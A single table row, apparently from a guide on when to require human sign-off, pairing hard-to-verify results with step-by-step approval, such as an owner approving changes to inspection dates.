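| The result is hard to verify | Approval of each step | The owner approves any change to the inspection dates |
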